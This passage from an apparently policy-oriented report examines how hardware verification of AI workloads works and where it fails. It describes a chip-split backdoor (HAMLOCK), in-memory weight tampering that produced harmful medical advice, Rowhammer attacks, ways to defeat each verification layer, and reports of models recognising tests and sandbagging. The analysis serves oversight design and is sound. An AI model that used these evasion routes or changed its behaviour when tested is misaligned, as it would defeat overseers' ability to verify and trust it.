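LR = P(E | known computation, acceptable behaviour) / P(E | known computation, unacceptable behaviour) = 1

Apart from noise, the computation determines the side-channel trace, and whether the answer is harmful has no separate effect on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that searches a program for security holes. The hardware cannot reveal whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

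Misbehaviour that requires undeclared computing, such as an AI system starting extra copies of itself, is a partial exception, because a sensor might detect the extra work. That would be evidence about the fourth premise, though, and a normal trace would not rule out harmful answers.

Behaviour can also change with very little computation. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. The tightest limit Kimpson and colleagues calculated for hidden work was 5.9% of an A100's capacity. So an operator could probably fine-tune away a model's safeguards without using enough extra energy to raise an alarm.

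Even perfect verification that a developer followed a rule does not show that the rule works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a verifier might prove that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, but somebody would still have to establish that models below that limit are safe enough. The paper treats writing good rules and designing good tests as separate unsolved problems.

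### A harmless model on a malicious chip

Testing a model on a trusted computer may not show how it will behave on the operator's chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that makes the model behave differently on the two machines.

The attack splits a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, between the model and the chip. The attacker slightly changes at most three of the model's neurons so that they react unusually strongly when an image contains the trigger, such as a small red square. On an ordinary chip, these changes have almost no effect on the model's answer. The malicious chip has one small circuit that detects the strong reaction and another that changes the answer.

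The simplest version of the backdoor misclassified every image containing the trigger when the model ran on the malicious chip, across four sets of test images. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the model misclassified fewer than 1% of those images without the malicious chip. Two programs for detecting tampered models found nothing, because they look for a trigger that makes the model itself give wrong answers, and this trigger works only when the model runs on the malicious chip.

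In this scenario, the chip's manufacturer deceives the model's owner, so an operator could declare everything honestly and still run a system that misbehaves. The first premise therefore has to cover the chip's circuits as well as its key. The malicious circuits added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, and circuits this small are very hard to find. Amgain and colleagues judged side-channel testing impractical for detecting them, but did not try it.

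Testing the model on the chip that will run it is better, but the test has to include the trigger. Re-running answers on a trusted chip has the same limitation. The two chips would give different answers to a triggered request, but if only one request in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of including one. The attacker can also design the circuit to stay dormant until the chip has processed a certain number of requests, which would defeat any test that ends earlier.

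Amgain and colleagues tested image classifiers on designs for custom chips, of the kind used in phones and cars, and excluded GPUs. Nobody has shown that their approach works on a data-centre GPU. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the approach to extend to language models on custom chips. As a defence, he recommends inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it is in use.

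### Weights that change after loading

In 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that needs no malicious chip. Its researchers altered a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia system, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it.

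The attacker needs access to a helper computer in the data centre, either a data processing unit, which can reach the server's memory, or a baseboard management controller, which staff use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off.

Nvidia told CNN that it had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry did not already know about, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium answered that how well the protections work depends on how people configure and use them. Two outside experts found the research credible, and one of them said the attack was fundamentally the same as others that access memory directly. These positions are compatible because a well-known attack can still succeed on a badly configured machine. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities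 that the company's own security researchers had found in management controller firmware and nine working exploits they had built.

Nvidia's reply is less reassuring when the operator is the suspect. An operator already controls both helper computers and chooses the security settings, so it doesn't need to break in. The verifier would need separate evidence that the protections were on and stayed on.

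A check at start-up would miss a later change to the model's weights. A power meter would probably miss it too, since the altered model does the same number of operations. Re-running answers could reveal the change, but only if the sample includes answers produced while the altered weights were in place. If they were in place for one hour in a 30-day month, a random sample of 300 answers from that month would have about a one in three chance of including any from that hour. The verifier therefore has to keep sampling for as long as the system is in use.

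Attackers can also damage weights by accessing one part of a GPU's memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring parts. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* warns that this could wreck a model's accuracy. Nvidia recommended error correction as the defence, but TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that a later version of the attack works on four Nvidia workstation cards even with error correction turned on. The H100 uses a different type of memory, so these results don't show that it has the same weakness.

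### When the tested model is the deployed model

If the verifier can rule out both kinds of attack, it can show that the deployed system is the one that passed the tests. This still does not guarantee that it will behave as it did in the tests. A model's output y depends on its weights w and its input x:

y = f(x; w)

Matching the tested system to the deployed one establishes that both use the same weights, w, but test inputs differ from those in real use. The test result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way on both kinds of input.

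If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, and the tests are a fair sample of real requests, the verifier can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of real requests. But suppose the model behaved well in 900 of the tests because it recognised them as tests. Then only the other 100 are evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and they show, with the same confidence, only that it misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests set no limit on how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect one. The verifier usually does not know how many tests the model recognised.

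This is already a practical problem. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour, and thought they might do so more consistently than researchers believed. A model could also sandbag, or deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because somebody told it to or of its own accord.

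Monitoring a system in use avoids some of these problems, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

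Hardware verification helps when the operator, rather than the model, recognises the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a dishonest operator might spot a tester by their questions or internet address and fake the results, for example by answering with a safer model. Re-running the computation could expose that swap. If the model itself recognises the test, there is no swap to find, because the same weights run both times.

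Petrie and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could verify that nobody trained a model to underperform on tests, but they consider this very difficult to do while keeping the training details private. This verification would also be of limited use against a model that had learned to recognise tests without anybody intending it.

### Six layers of evidence

No single method supports all six premises, so several proposals combine methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers, each of which is meant to answer four questions on its own:

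- Did the declared work run as declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does the operator have hidden data centres?

In the layer named after physical sensors, the sensors answer only the third of the four questions. Re-running part of the work answers the first, and testing the model on trusted chips answers the second. To answer the fourth, inspectors would track AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. The proposal treats methods that only distinguish training from inference as supplements, because they are too coarse to fully answer any of the questions.

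A cheater can choose which question to get around. If the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a violation through each of the first three questions but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheater will build a hidden data centre, even if the verifier has better power sensors.

The proposal describes the layers as largely independent, but some of them share weaknesses.

| Layer | Main way to defeat it | Other layers at risk from the same failure |
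|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Exploit a flaw or back door in the chip | Any layer that analyses its data on the same type of chip |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Tamper with the taps or the computers that analyse their data | Physical sensors |
| Physical sensors, with re-running | Tamper with the sensors or the computers that analyse their data | Network taps |
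| Whistleblower programmes | Limit the secret to a small, loyal group | Interviews and, to some extent, intelligence |
| Interviews with staff | Limit the secret to people who can lie convincingly | Whistleblower programmes and, to some extent, intelligence |
| National intelligence | Use good counterintelligence | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, if it includes close surveillance of staff |

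The chip's own security, the devices around it, and the people therefore form three roughly independent groups. But the first two overlap if the verifier re-runs work on the operator's type of chip, because a back door in that type of chip could affect both. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain attack the more serious threat from governments, since altering chips one at a time would be too slow to affect thousands of them.

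Combining verification layers helps much less when the layers share a weakness. Suppose three layers each miss 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of violations will get past all three. If half of each layer's misses come from one shared weakness, about 10% will.

The people-based layers also protect the others, because tampering with chips or sensors requires staff who might report it. People-based layers are the quickest to set up, but they may weaken as AI takes over more of the work. The paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and a project that needed only ten people would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

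None of the layers solves the problem of a model that recognises tests. If the model hides its behaviour during the agreed test, the chips can still sign the result, the sensor readings can still show that the test ran, and the staff can still truthfully say that they know of no violation.

### Building the checks into the hardware

O'Gara and colleagues describe four uses for security features in AI hardware: reporting what a chip has trained or run, verifying which chips are connected, checking a chip's location, and making a chip work only while it has a valid licence. An owner who defeated the chip's protection against tampering might defeat all four at once, so they count as one layer rather than four.

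Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which a guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with both chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could read the instructions and data going in and out, so it could provide much better evidence about code and weights than a power sensor can. It could also enforce rules, for example by requiring regular tests during training and stopping the run if the model became too capable. The enclosure would protect all these functions, so a single successful attack on it could undermine them all.

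Such devices would take years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding hardware to existing chips and giving the job to the card that connects a server to the network. Early versions might rely on ordinary locks, seals and cameras, and would then share weaknesses with the sensor layer.

An agreement could hold even if these systems did not catch every violation immediately. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple game-theory model to show that an agreement could be stable if detection is quick enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75%, countries see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and they do not value winning far above keeping the existing balance of power.

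Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to being usable. Coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are possible now. Cryptographic proofs of training and chips that count their own operations would be more useful for a treaty, but still need basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

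### The case for and against physical sensing

Physical sensors could help fill that gap because they work with existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even if each GPU needed $200 of sensor parts, the parts for all 4 million would cost $800 million, although installation, seals and inspections would add a great deal. If a sensor has a design flaw, the verifier can replace it without replacing the GPU. Off-chip sensors also don't depend on the operator's software.

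The main objections concern access and secrecy. The operator has to let somebody install and inspect equipment beside its most valuable machines, and that equipment could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, the two sides could agree on a simple open design, keep the sensors off the internet, and take apart a random sample of them. These precautions are a lot of work for thousands of sensors, and a government that fears espionage may still refuse.

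A sensor's margin of error can also hide large-scale AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines such work as the use of thousands of chips for several months. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, a 5% margin of error equals the output of 5,000 GPUs, which is large-scale by that definition. Improvements in chips and algorithms also let developers do more with that 5% each year. Sensors are therefore most useful while a small amount of undeclared work can do little harm.

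Ansari also warns that weak mechanisms can create a false sense of security and delay work on better ones. This risk is greatest if people take "verified" to mean "safe". A certificate should therefore state the claim the verifier checked, such as the amount of computation or the identity of the model, and report tests of behaviour separately.

### What the law requires

As of April 2026, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom did not require AI developers to let anyone check their workloads with physical measurements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on the developers of such models. The US reporting rule was no longer in force, and the UK tested models by agreement with their developers. Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check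 the amounts of computation developers reported.

International proposals were still concepts or in early negotiations. According to Scripps News, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a 2026 White House meeting but reached no substantive agreement on it. Export controls and rules on chip location do not show what the chips compute.

Cloud companies already collect some of the necessary measurements, recording chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. Electricity meters also measure how much power whole data centres use. A regulator could ask for these records without installing anything, but would have to rely on the companies to keep them honestly.
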